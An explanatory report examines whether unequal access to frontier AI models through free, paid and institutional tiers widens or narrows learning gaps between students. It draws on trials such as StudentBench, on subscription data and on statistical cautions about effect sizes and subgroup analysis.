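# Does unequal access to frontier AI widen or narrow gaps in learning?

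## What does it mean for AI to widen or narrow a learning gap?

Students now commonly use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT to explain topics, check proofs, draft essays and write code. The most capable AI models available at a given time are called frontier models, and not every student can use them. A company may offer a weaker model for free and charge a monthly fee for a stronger one. One university may buy a licence for all its students while another buys none.

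An access tier is a level of service (free, paid or institutional) that determines which model a person may use and how much. Capability gating is when a company or government withholds a model, or some of its abilities, from certain users for reasons other than price, such as safety, age or country. A fifteen-year-old who cannot afford a subscription is limited by her access tier, but if the provider bars everyone under eighteen, she is limited by capability gating and paying would not give her access.

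Whether these barriers matter for education depends on how they affect the learning gap, which is the difference in average learning outcomes between two groups of students. A learning outcome is what a person knows or can do later without AI help.

### Which groups?

Researchers mainly group students by prior attainment (their scores before the study began) or by background (family income, school or country). The two overlap, since poorer students tend to score lower, but a tool can narrow the gap by one measure and widen it by the other. For example, if only well-funded schools buy an AI tutor that helps the weakest pupils in each classroom most, the gap by prior attainment shrinks within those schools, while the gap between those schools and the rest grows.

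Evidence on the second kind of gap is thin. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review of 818 papers relevant to schools, found 20 with strong causal evidence. Of those, 14 concerned students' own use of AI, and none of the 14 took place in an American school. Few causal studies examined equity. The review lists as open questions whether AI does more for students who already have strong preparation and support, and how costs and licensing determine which schools get the better tools.

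### Learning and assisted performance

Assisted performance is the quality or speed of a person's work while AI is available. It is a different measure from how well the person works without AI, since a student can write an excellent essay with a chatbot and a poor one without it.

Fan (2026) puts this in symbols in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. *Y* is the immediate output, such as an essay, code, or a solved problem. *K₀* and *K₁* are what the person can do without the tool before and after a period of use, including how much they retain over time and whether they can handle new problems. Learning is the change, *ΔK = K₁ − K₀*. *Y* and *ΔK* need not move together. Psychologists had established this well before chatbots, finding that practice that feels harder often produces more durable learning than easier practice, so a tool that takes over the effort may also take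 over some of the learning. The trials partly support this. Fesler and colleagues found that AI generally raised students' performance while they had it, but that results were mixed once they worked alone.

AI can narrow the gap in students' assisted performance without narrowing the gap in what they know. If everyone in a class submits a chatbot's essay, their marks will be nearly the same, even if some students know much less than others. A study in which weak writers catch up while using AI is therefore evidence that the gap in their work has narrowed, but not that the learning gap has. The result may still matter a good deal, since an employer who supplies the same AI will care about the work.

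Counting how students use AI does not show how much they learn either. Fan cites an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's Claude that classed about 47 per cent as "Direct", meaning that the student gave an instruction and took the output with little engagement. Nobody tested the students afterwards, so the analysis does not show that these conversations taught them nothing. Fan also compared the grades of 181 university students on assignments where they could use AI with their grades on supervised exams. The assignment grades were much higher, but assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so the difference is weak evidence of AI's effect.

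### How a trial measures a gain

Comparing students who use AI with those who don't is a misleading way to measure what AI does to students. J-PAL's *Rural Sanitation in Indonesia*, a teaching case from a research network that runs field experiments on poverty, illustrates the problem using the example of after-school tutoring. The children who sign up may be more motivated than the rest, or they may have lower grades. Either way, the comparison mixes the effect of tutoring with differences that existed before it began.

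A randomised trial avoids this problem by offering the tool to some students, chosen at random, and not to others. The two groups are alike on average at the start, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the offer.

Uptake is the share of people offered a tool who use it, and how much they use it. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of the offer, including on people who never use the tool. It is the right figure for a ministry deciding whether to buy licences, because some students will not use theirs. To estimate the effect on those who use the tool because of the offer, researchers divide the intent-to-treat effect by the difference in uptake between the two groups. In J-PAL's worked example, 66 per cent of the villages assigned to a sanitation programme got it, as did 13.8 per cent of the comparison villages, a difference in uptake of 0.522. Toilet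 ownership was 79 per cent in the assigned villages and 60 per cent in the comparison villages, so the intent-to-treat effect was 19 percentage points. Dividing 19 by 0.522 gives an effect of about 36 points for households that got the programme because their village was assigned to it. Comparison groups in AI trials can also get the treatment, and probably do so more often, because the students own phones.

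Tests use different scales, so researchers usually report gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. They subtract the comparison group's average from the treated group's and divide by the SD. By a convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argued that these thresholds are far too high for education. A trial of intensive daily tutoring in Chicago high schools raised maths scores by 0.23 SD, which is small by Cohen's standard but, by Kraft's calculation, moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 59th. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, Kraft's survey of education trials in rich countries found a median effect of 0.10 SD, and he proposed calling anything above 0.20 large.

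The first of two cautions about this unit is that effect sizes from different tests may not be comparable. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, examined reading programmes in poorer countries and found that reading one extra word per minute corresponded to anything from 0.03 to 0.55 SD, depending on the study. Kraft adds that effects are often two to four times as large on tests that researchers design around their own programme as on broad state tests. An AI tutor that raises scores by 0.3 SD on its makers' quiz is therefore not necessarily more effective than one that raises them by 0.1 SD on a national exam.

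An average gain, however large, doesn't show whether a gap has changed unless the gain is measured separately for each group. In one study that Kraft discusses, free school breakfasts raised maths scores by 0.09 SD, which equals 11 per cent of the gap between Black and white students in the United States. That doesn't mean breakfasts close 11 per cent of the gap, because if both groups gain 0.09 SD, the gap stays the same.

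### Did one group gain more than the other?

Published claims most often go wrong when a trial finds a statistically significant gain among strong students, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, but no significant gain among weak students. Researchers then conclude that the tool helps strong students and not weak ones, which does not follow from those results.

Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026), in *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, show why with an invented drug trial of 760 patients. The drug cut the risk of death by 27 per cent among the 500 older patients, which was statistically significant. It cut the risk by 29 per cent among the 260 younger patients, but this result was not significant because the group was too small for the trial to estimate the effect precisely. The right procedure is an interaction test, which compares the difference between the two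 effects with the uncertainty in that difference. Here it gave a p-value of 0.89, so there was no sign of a difference between old and young. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote about this error in a 2005 post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, after seeing a leading political scientist and a psychologist both make it within a couple of weeks.

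The error is easy to make because splitting a sample reduces precision. If a trial is big enough to detect a given effect 80% of the time, and its sample is split into two equal groups, each group has only about a 50% chance of showing the same effect. So even if the tool works equally well for everyone, about half of such trials will find a significant effect in one group but not the other.

The uncertainty around a difference in effect between two halves of a sample is twice the uncertainty around the overall effect, so detecting that difference takes four times as many students as detecting an average effect of the same size. Fan reports that controlled studies of AI and learning have had between tens of participants and about a thousand. With a thousand individually assigned students and no adjustment for earlier scores, a trial can reliably detect a difference in effect between the stronger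 and weaker halves only if it is at least about 0.35 SD, which is very large by Kraft's benchmarks. A finding of "no significant difference between strong and weak students" will often mean that the study was too small to detect one.

### The arithmetic of a gap

Suppose good estimates exist for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Each group's average changes by its uptake times its effect per user. The gap changes by the difference between the two products:

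$$\text{change in gap} = (u_A \times e_A) - (u_D \times e_D)$$

Here *u* is uptake, treated for simplicity as the share of students who use the tool, *e* is the effect per user in SD, and *A* and *D* mark the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. A positive result means the gap widens. Both effects must use the SD of all students together, because the same five-point gain would look bigger when measured against the smaller SD of a group whose scores bunch closely.

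The figures below are hypothetical.

| Case | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal uptake | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 | widens by 0.045 SD |
| Equal uptake | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 | narrows by 0.06 SD |
| Harmful tool, unequal uptake | 0.6 × −0.2 = −0.12 | 0.3 × −0.2 = −0.06 | narrows by 0.06 SD |

In the first case, disadvantaged students who use the tool gain more than advantaged users, but the gap still widens because half as many disadvantaged students use it. A trial that reported only the effect on users would have made the tool look like an equaliser. The gap would hold steady if the disadvantaged group's uptake were about 0.43.

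The second and third cases change the gap by the same amount, but both groups end up knowing more in the second and less in the third. In the third, the gap narrows only because the advantaged students used the harmful tool more. Interpreting a narrower gap therefore requires knowing how each group's average changed.

Moving from the first case to the second also assumes that students who join later gain as much as those already using the tool, which may not hold. The economist David McKenzie shows in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* that the average effect of an offer is uptake times the average effect of the programme, plus a second term that is positive when the people who stand to gain most are more likely to take it up. Suppose the keenest disadvantaged students start first and gain 0.35 SD each, while the next 30 per cent gain only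 0.10. The group's average then rises by 0.135 instead of 0.21, and the gap still widens a little despite equal uptake. Later adopters may instead gain more than earlier ones. McKenzie's example is badly managed firms that do not know they are badly managed, so the firms a programme would help most are the last to sign up. Students who cannot tell that they have misunderstood something are a similar case.

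### Where the numbers come from

An uptake of 0.3 could mean that half the group has access and 60 per cent of those students use the tool, or that everybody has access and 30 per cent use it. Free licences could double uptake in the first case but would not change it in the second.

Veinot and colleagues trace how a new health technology changes existing inequalities through a chain of access, uptake, adherence and effectiveness. *Equity and Accessibility of Washington State's COVID-19 Digital Exposure Notification Tool* applied this chain to a system of pandemic alerts. For AI in education, the corresponding links are who has access to which model, whether a stronger model teaches better than a weaker one, who uses what they have, and who gains from using it. A break at any link changes the outcome. For example, if stronger models teach no better, a paid tier may improve homework marks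 without increasing learning.

Earlier educational technology gives some reason to worry. *Understanding Quality Characteristics of EdTech* (Haßler, Huntington and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds research on what works in schools. Kempner reports in *Harnessing the potential of EdTech* that the meta-analysis covered 189 studies and found a positive average effect, but a smaller one for socio-economically disadvantaged pupils. She adds that far fewer studies measure the effect on those pupils, so that figure is less certain. The lower average could come from less use, a smaller gain per user, or both, and a school would need to know which before it could respond.

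## Who gets the strongest AI, and who pays for it?

Anyone with a phone can use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for free, within the limits that companies and governments set for safety, age or country, but free accounts don't include regular use of the strongest model. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, compared the free and paid versions of these three, Grok and Perplexity on 6 September 2026. Each company offers a small, fast model and a larger one that reasons better, and free users mostly get the small one. None of the free versions expires after a trial period. Vonk is a blogger who pays for Claude and Gemini himself, and he relied on the companies' published information for the paid versions of the other three.

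### What each plan buys

OpenAI sold these ChatGPT plans to individuals in autumn 2026, at American prices.

| Plan | Monthly price | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Unlimited text chat with a light model, and small allowances for stronger models, file uploads, images, voice and research |
| Go | $8 | Unlimited text chat, with larger allowances for the rest |
| Plus | $20 | A stronger model in ordinary chat, and a metered allowance for longer tasks |
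| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | A larger allowance at each price; the $500 plan adds a service called Astra Ultrafast |

The Pro prices come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* as it stood in late September. The Go price comes from *ChatGPT Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a listing whose editors checked it on 5 November. *ChatGPT gratis* (Medina, 2026) describes the free plan, based on OpenAI's price page of 17 November.

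Until August, a large part of the difference between free and paying ChatGPT users was how many messages they could send. Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), a June story from NPR, put the free limit at ten messages every five hours, after which ChatGPT switched to a weaker model. That is at most 48 messages a day, against 1,280 for a Plus subscriber. OpenAI then lifted the cap on text for free accounts but kept limits on images, voice and some other features, as Bonifacic (2026) reported on 6 August in *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*. Gizchina's *OpenAI Is Removing ChatGPT's Text Limits Next Week* (2026) reports that the change also covered Go accounts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* (2026) notes that the same announcement included a new option for Plus and Pro users that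 produces more reliable answers. A student on the free plan can now ask as many questions as she likes, but a weaker model answers most of them.

A student on the free plan also can't give the AI as much text at once. According to OpenAI figures cited by Vonk, the free plan accepts about 12 pages, Plus 40 and the most expensive plan 250. A student could paste a whole 30-page article into Plus, but less than half of it into the free version.

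The strongest models reach the expensive plans first, with limits on use. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to Pro and the costlier business plans, with Plus subscribers due to follow within days. According to Pixel Magazine's *OpenAI liga o GPT-6 Astra aos planos topo, mas corta nas mensagens* (2026), a Plus subscriber could expect between 5 and 45 Astra messages in each five-hour window, while a subscriber to the $200-a-month plan could expect between 100 and 900, or twenty times as many for ten times the price. Every plan allowed about twice as many messages with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which costs less to run. Only the top plans included Astra Pro, a still more capable version, with 200 messages a week on the $200 plan and 50 on the $100 plan.

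Those allowances have already changed, so the same monthly fee does not always buy the same amount of frontier AI. By the end of September OpenAI had cut the usage included in new $200 subscriptions without changing the price. In November it replaced both models with GPT-6.2 versions. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Admits GPT-6.2 Billing Error* that GPT-6.2 Sol has run ordinary chat for Plus and higher plans since 23 November, while subscribers reach the stronger Astra through Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for long tasks and for programming. A few days later OpenAI admitted that it had been undercounting use of the new models. Barlow (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* that, after the correction, paying users could hit their limits up to 40 per cent sooner.

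What subscribers can do after reaching their usage limit now also depends on money. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, from early November, describes the system that starts in December for Plus, Pro and business plans. Each subscriber will get one allowance, counted in tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and stronger models and harder tasks will use it up faster. Subscribers who run out can wait for it to refill, move to a more expensive plan or buy credits. Quick chat with the lightest model will not count toward the allowance, so subscribers who run out can still use it.

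Google prices its plans similarly. In April 2026, AI Pro cost $19.99 a month and AI Ultra $249.99, according to PYMNTS's *The Revenue Models Behind Today's Top AI Platforms*. People can also avoid subscriptions by downloading an open model and running it on their own machine. Caribou, in an essay on how people pay for AI, calls this inexpensive and private, but it requires good hardware and technical skill, and few people choose it.

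### Who pays

The best evidence on who buys these plans is British. Nikhil Datta, Peter Lambert and Patrick Schneider, economists at the University of Warwick and Imperial Business School, studied anonymised bank and card transactions for their November 2026 paper *Who Pays for AI?*. By their estimate one adult in 20 pays for an AI tool, and the number of subscribers roughly doubles each year. University of Warwick's *UK’s AI subscription surge* lists the main differences between groups:

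- People in the top fifth by earnings subscribe at nearly twice the rate of those in the bottom fifth.
- Under-30s are five times as likely to pay as over-60s.
- Men are 27 per cent more likely to subscribe than women.
- In office-based jobs 16 per cent of people subscribe, compared with 2.5 per cent of nurses and midwives.

Whether people buy AI varies far more by occupation than by earnings. Datta explains that people buy it partly for its usefulness at work, so some of the difference between high and low earners may come from their jobs and not from what they can afford. A nurse on a decent salary, for example, may see little use for it.

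Recent AI subscribers are more like the general population than early subscribers were. Early subscribers earned 70 per cent more than the average worker, while recent ones earn 30 per cent more. Men outnumbered women three to one among early subscribers and 1.2 to one among new subscribers in 2026, according to the University of Warwick's *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year* (2026).

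The British data cover only personal payments, so they leave out free use and licences that employers buy. A lawyer whose firm supplies a frontier model looks the same in the data as someone who has never used a chatbot. If firms buy licences mainly for well-paid office staff, the gap in access to paid AI is wider than the card data show.

In July 2026, the research institute Epoch AI surveyed 1,103 employed American adults, 469 of whom had used AI for work in the past week. It asked those 469 whether their main tool came through an employer's subscription, their own, both or a free plan, and then compared occupations. Each occupational group had between 49 and 207 people, so the survey can show large differences between occupations but not exact levels. Even when a parent's employer pays for AI, students may gain little from it, because company accounts often restrict personal use.

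Few Americans seem to pay for AI. In June, NPR's *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) reported that 3 per cent of households paid for personal use, based on the Bank of America Institute's analysis of its customers' transactions in February. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* gives about 2 per cent, many of them upper-income households, based on PNC Bank's data. Researchers led by Mark Egan at Harvard Business School used a much larger set of card records, covering 174 million consumers, and found that 2.9 per cent paid for a major AI service in April 2026. *Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 20 to 45 per cent of subscribers were still paying after a year, depending on the provider.

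The three sources agree on how many households pay for AI, but the two banks differ widely on growth. Bank of America's researchers counted about 10 per cent more paying households than a year before, and PNC's counted about 155 per cent more. Each bank's data cover only its own customers, so they can be badly misleading about households in general. *Middle-class South Africa is ditching streaming for AI* (Ndlovu, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Discovery Bank's Visa clients in South Africa paid for chatbots, but that is not a national figure.

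Income is also linked to which assistant people use, whether or not they pay. Epoch and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed Americans in March and April 2026, and The Decoder, a technology news site, published the breakdown. About 80 per cent of Claude's weekly users lived in households earning over $100,000, against 60 per cent of ChatGPT's, 56 per cent of Gemini's and 37 per cent of Meta AI's. But only 6 per cent of high earners used Claude, and 44 per cent used no AI at all.

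### Students

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, commissioned a poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025. In *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) report that 95 per cent used AI in at least one way, up from 66 per cent two years earlier, which leaves little room for a gap among students in who uses AI at all.

Students from better-off homes used AI more for some tasks. HEPI split the students by social grade, which depends on the job of the household's main earner. Among students from managerial and professional homes, 59 per cent generated text with tools such as ChatGPT, compared with 51 per cent of those whose main earner did manual work or had no job. About a fifth of the better-off group used AI to write code, and a similar share used it to analyse data, compared with 13 per cent of the other group for each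 task.

Stephenson and Armstrong doubt that cost explains all of this, since ChatGPT has a free version. Their poll gives that doubt some support. Only about 17 per cent of students said the cost of tools put them off AI, compared with 42 per cent who were put off by the fear of being accused of cheating. By then 38 per cent of students had AI tools from their university, so a growing number did not need to buy their own. The gap in coding and data analysis could also reflect the subjects that students from different backgrounds choose, because a computing student has more reason to generate code than a history student.

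A second British survey suggests that fear of punishment may matter more than money. Jim Dickinson's article *Disadvantage is a predictor of AI use* (2026), published on the higher-education website Wonkhe, draws on responses from 1,055 students at 52 institutions. Students eligible for means-tested funding were nine percentage points less likely than other students to use AI on assessed work. Of the eligible students, 45 per cent thought that avoiding AI put them at a disadvantage, compared with 62 per cent of the rest. Dickinson suggests that poorer students may be more cautious, because a misconduct charge does more harm to someone who can't afford to repeat a year, or that they may be less interested in using AI to get through a degree. He leans towards the second explanation, based on students' written comments.

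The two groups also used AI differently. Among students not eligible for means-tested funding, 32 per cent used it mainly to understand concepts or material, compared with 17 per cent of eligible students, who more often used it to plan, structure and produce work. If that pattern is real, counting users understates the difference between the groups, because students probably do not learn equally well from using AI to explain material and using it to produce work. These figures are self-reported, though, and nobody tested what the students had learned.

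Both surveys count users of any plan, free or paid, so their percentages don't show whether children of richer parents are more likely to have the stronger models. Card data can't show this either, because the British economists rank people by their own earnings, and a student with wealthy parents may earn nothing and have a subscription charged to a parent's card.

### Across countries

A subscription with the same price everywhere takes a larger share of income in poorer countries. Twenty dollars a month is $240 a year, which is 0.4 per cent of a $60,000 income and 4 per cent of a $6,000 one. OpenAI does adjust some prices. Medina reports that Go costs 110 pesos a month in Mexico, Plus costs 399 and Pro starts at 1,700. Plus costs 3.6 times as much as Go there, compared with 2.5 times in the United States, so Go, the paid plan furthest from the frontier, is about a third cheaper relative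 to Plus in Mexico.

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compares conversations with the free version of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024, grouping countries by income and language. The sample includes only people who already used the chatbot, so it can show what users in each country did with it but not how many people there had access.

### Is the access gap closing?

The gap between free and paid access to AI is narrowing for ordinary chat, now that free users have no cap on text, but it has widened at the top of the price list. In December 2024, OpenAI's most expensive personal plan cost $200 a month, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* (2024) promised unlimited access to the company's smartest model of the time. The most expensive plan now costs $500, and the $200 plan limits use. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told NPR that OpenAI would probably always offer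 a free version of it. He did not say the same of its successor, an assistant that would act on the user's behalf and might cost too much to give away.

The subscription gap between high and low earners is probably narrowing as a ratio but widening in percentage points. New British subscribers earn closer to the average than early ones did, but they still earn 30 per cent more than the average worker, so higher earners are still signing up at a faster rate than lower earners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that subscriptions rise over a year from 6 to 10 per cent of the top fifth of earners and from 3 to 6 per cent of the bottom fifth. The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.7, while the difference grows from three points to four. Cancellations could alter these trends, since most American subscribers seem to leave within a year and the British figures on new subscribers do not show who leaves.

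The effect of paid plans on learning gaps depends on the percentage-point difference in subscription rates between groups. If a paid plan raised its users' learning by as much as 0.2 SD, a four-point difference would widen the gap by 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008 SD, which is too small for an ordinary trial to detect. The difference among students by family income may well be bigger, because young adults are much more likely to pay than older ones. A 20-point difference would widen the gap by 0.04 SD. Subscriptions at today's levels could still matter a great deal to individual students competing for a few places. But they can change the average gap much only if paying becomes far more common among better-off students than it is among adults now, or if students learn far more from the stronger models than from the free ones.

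## Does a stronger or paid model teach better?

Paying for a stronger AI model widens the learning gap only if students learn more from it than from a free one. Researchers could find out directly by randomly giving some students a paid subscription, leaving the rest on the free plan and later testing everyone without AI, but nobody seems to have published such a trial. Researchers usually compare students who have AI with students who don't, and give the whole AI group the same tool. The self-study trial in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), for example, limited its AI group to the free version of ChatGPT.

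Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, came closest. They randomly assigned students to different AI models and then tested them without help.

### A trial that varied the model

Handshake AI funded the study and recruited 2,383 adults, most aged 18 to 24, to practise for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. It offered them $50 for completing a session. Each student took a 27-question test in maths or verbal reasoning, spent an hour in an assigned group, then took a second test with new questions of matched difficulty. During the hour, most students worked by text chat with one of 13 AI tutors, without knowing which model they had. Others had a human tutor on a video call, and a control group watched videos unrelated to the exam. All the AI tutors for a subject had the same instructions to teach the method and not give away answers.

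These are some of the average gains, adjusted for starting scores.

| Condition | Gain (percentage points) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, with long reasoning | 16.0 | 13.7 to 18.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 | 13.4 to 17.9 |
| Human tutors | 14.9 | 12.4 to 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.3 | 11.8 to 16.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 | 10.7 to 15.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.0 | 10.9 to 15.0 |
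| Opus 5 | 12.6 | 9.8 to 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.1 | 9.7 to 14.5 |
| Unrelated videos | 7.8 | 5.8 to 9.7 |

AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 points more than the videos did, or 0.3 SD of the students' starting scores. The choice of AI tutor made little difference. Results for the 12 tutors that taught both subjects ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points, and the differences among them were not statistically significant (p = 0.755). With about 160 sessions each, 12 equally good tutors would typically show a spread of about 4 points by chance, as they did in the trial. Computing for an hour of tutoring cost $21.24 with GPT-5.5 Pro and less than seven cents with Gemma 4 31B, a small open model.

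The trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for stronger models. GPT-5.5 Pro's students gained 2.6 points more than Gemma's, but the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 6 points, or 0.29 SD. Pooling the models gives a more precise estimate. The flagship models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 5 and both settings of Opus 4.8) beat the six cheaper ones by about 1.3 points on average, or 0.07 SD, a borderline statistically significant difference. Nobody planned this comparison in advance, so it is only a rough guide. If the estimate is right and the share of students using a flagship model is 20 percentage points higher among better-off students, the learning gap would widen by about 0.01 SD (0.2 × 0.07).

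The models differed much more in experts' judgments than in students' scores. Fifty-one experienced GRE tutors compared pairs of lesson plans without knowing which model had written them. They clearly preferred some models' plans, and Anthropic's Opus models did especially well, yet Opus 5's students had the third-smallest gain of the 12. The lesson plans tutors preferred did not reliably lead to more learning, at least within an hour.

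Reply speed may be part of the reason. GPT-5.5 Pro typically took 31 seconds to reply, and GPT-5.4 mini took 1.9. In the maths sessions, students who waited longer sent fewer messages, students who sent fewer messages got fewer practice problems right, and those students gained less. However, Northcutt and colleagues did not vary speed separately, and the pattern was not significant in verbal reasoning. Across the 12 models, reply time was almost unrelated to the average gain.

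The trial measured one hour of study and tested students immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether a stronger model helps more over a term. It covered maths only up to high-school algebra, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than any it tested. Among the top quarter of maths students, the differences between tutors were inconclusive, so the trial also provides little evidence on whether strong students benefit more from strong models.

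### Comparing free and paying students

Surveys of people who already pay are much weaker evidence. *Intelligence for Paid Users Only* (Amram, Hendel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 76 undergraduates in January 2025 and found no significant difference between free and paying ChatGPT users in academic self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to do academic work). It did not measure learning. Even if half the students had paid, a sample of 76 could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more, and students who pay may differ from the rest in many other ways.

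Few students pay for AI. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) surveyed students at Middlebury College in the United States and found that 88 per cent of those who used AI relied on free ChatGPT. It concludes that most students did not find the paid features worth the price. Students were judging value for money, though, and may not know which tool would teach them more.

### Scoring the teaching without students

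A cheaper approach is to have a judge score each model's answers. *FairTutor* (Xu, 2026) generated 50 student questions in maths, reading, writing, science and language learning. It used GPT-5 as the premium model and Qwen3-8B, a small model, as the cheap one. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Correctness counted for 30 per cent of the total, and clarity and scaffolding (step-by-step support) for 20 per cent each.

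GPT-5 scored 4.874 overall and Qwen3-8B scored 4.400. Xu calls this difference of 0.474 the access-tier advantage gap. Qwen3-8B, the cheap model, was nearly as accurate, at 4.680 against 5.000, but much weaker on scaffolding, or helping the student work out the answer, at 3.640 against 4.640.

FairTutor is a system that reduces this gap by sending only some questions to the expensive model:

1. The cheap model identifies the subject, level and difficulty of the question and chooses a teaching strategy, such as a hint or a worked example.
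2. It writes an answer, and a cheap evaluator scores it.
3. If the answer scores at least 4.0, or 4.2 for hard or risky questions, and has no serious weakness, the student receives it.
4. If the answer falls a little short, the cheap model rewrites it using the evaluator's comments, and the evaluator scores it again.
5. If the answer is wrong, unsafe or still too weak, the question goes to GPT-5.

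GPT-5 answered 18 per cent of the questions. The gap fell to 0.114, at an estimated 28.4 per cent of the cost of using GPT-5 for everything, excluding the cost of scoring. With a stricter threshold of 4.5, the gap fell to 0.082 at about a third of the cost. At a threshold of about 4.8, the system scored higher than GPT-5 alone and still cost over 20 per cent less. Xu suggests that the planning step gave GPT-5 better guidance than the question alone would have. If so, part of the difference between a good AI tutor and a poor one comes from the instructions given to the model, which a school could supply itself.

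GPT-5 was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own style. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4, ranked the five systems in the same order but agreed only moderately with GPT-5 on individual answers (a correlation of 0.53). No students took part, and such scores may not predict learning. In *StudentBench*, the models differed far more clearly in expert ratings than in students' gains.

### What happens when workers get better AI

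Researchers have also varied model strength in experiments on work, measuring how well people performed with AI help. The models are now old, but the experiments show how people respond to a better tool.

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or to no AI. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to build them. For each tenfold increase in compute, translators finished 12.3 per cent faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Stronger models also narrowed the gap in speed. Each tenfold increase cut the time taken by 21.1 per cent for translators who had been slower than the median on a first task without AI, and by 4.9 per cent for the faster ones.

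A second *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8 per cent but did not improve the quality of the finished work. On analytical tasks, people scored about 3.5 out of 7 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they had. The best models scored above 6 on their own. People improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. If students are similar, some will fail to benefit from a better answer because they can't tell that it is better.

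Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, studied how much of a better model's benefit depends on its users. In December 2023 they asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by writing at least ten prompts for an image generator, either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3. People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target by about 0.19 standard deviations. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced 51 per cent of this improvement. The rest came from DALL-E 3 users writing different prompts, which were 24 per cent longer on average. In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts without their knowledge before DALL-E 3 received them. This erased 58 per cent of the benefit, because GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning.

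The weaker performers gained more from the upgrade. A simple model in the paper shows why this might happen. A person with skill *s* uses an AI of capability *θ*, and each unit of effort costs *k*. If quality rises with effort but can't exceed 1, and people stop when more effort isn't worth the cost, the quality they reach is

$$Q^* = 1 - \frac{k}{\theta s}$$

If *k* is 0.1 and *θ* is 0.5, a person of skill 0.5 performs at 0.6 and a person of skill 1 performs at 0.8. When *θ* is 1, they perform at 0.8 and 0.9. Doubling the AI's capability halves the gap between them because the better performer was already close to the maximum. The formula does not represent what either person learns.

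Better AI can also make people try less. In the working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, who each judged job applicants' maths ability from 44 résumés. He randomly gave them perfect AI recommendations, good ones, worse ones or none, and told them which kind they had. Recruiters with higher-quality AI spent less time on each résumé and judged applicants less accurately than those with lower-quality AI. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters.

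Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which people check the AI's advice only when it leaves them unsure. Suppose a recruiter reads a résumé carefully when the AI's confidence is 60 per cent, but accepts its recommendation without reading when the confidence is 90 per cent. A better AI reaches high confidence more often, so she reads fewer résumés, and one in ten of the recommendations she accepts without reading is wrong. A student who skipped the effort in this way would lose practice even when the AI was right.

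### Better explanations or better homework?

The argument for stronger models is that they explain more clearly and make fewer mistakes. Mistakes probably harm students with low prior attainment most, because they are less likely to notice them. In the maths sessions of *StudentBench*, students disputed about 11 per cent of the practice answers they got from GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 2.4 per cent across all the models. Nobody checked how many of those disputes were justified. Students who used GPT-5.4 mini still learned about as much as the others.

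A stronger model could also hurt learning, because it completes homework more reliably. A student who loses marks to a weak model's wrong answer may decide to do the next problem herself, but she has no such reason to if the model is always right. The amount of harm can depend on the AI's instructions. In a trial in Turkish high schools, an ordinary chatbot lowered students' scores when they later worked without AI. A version of the same model that gave hints largely avoided this harm but did not raise scores.

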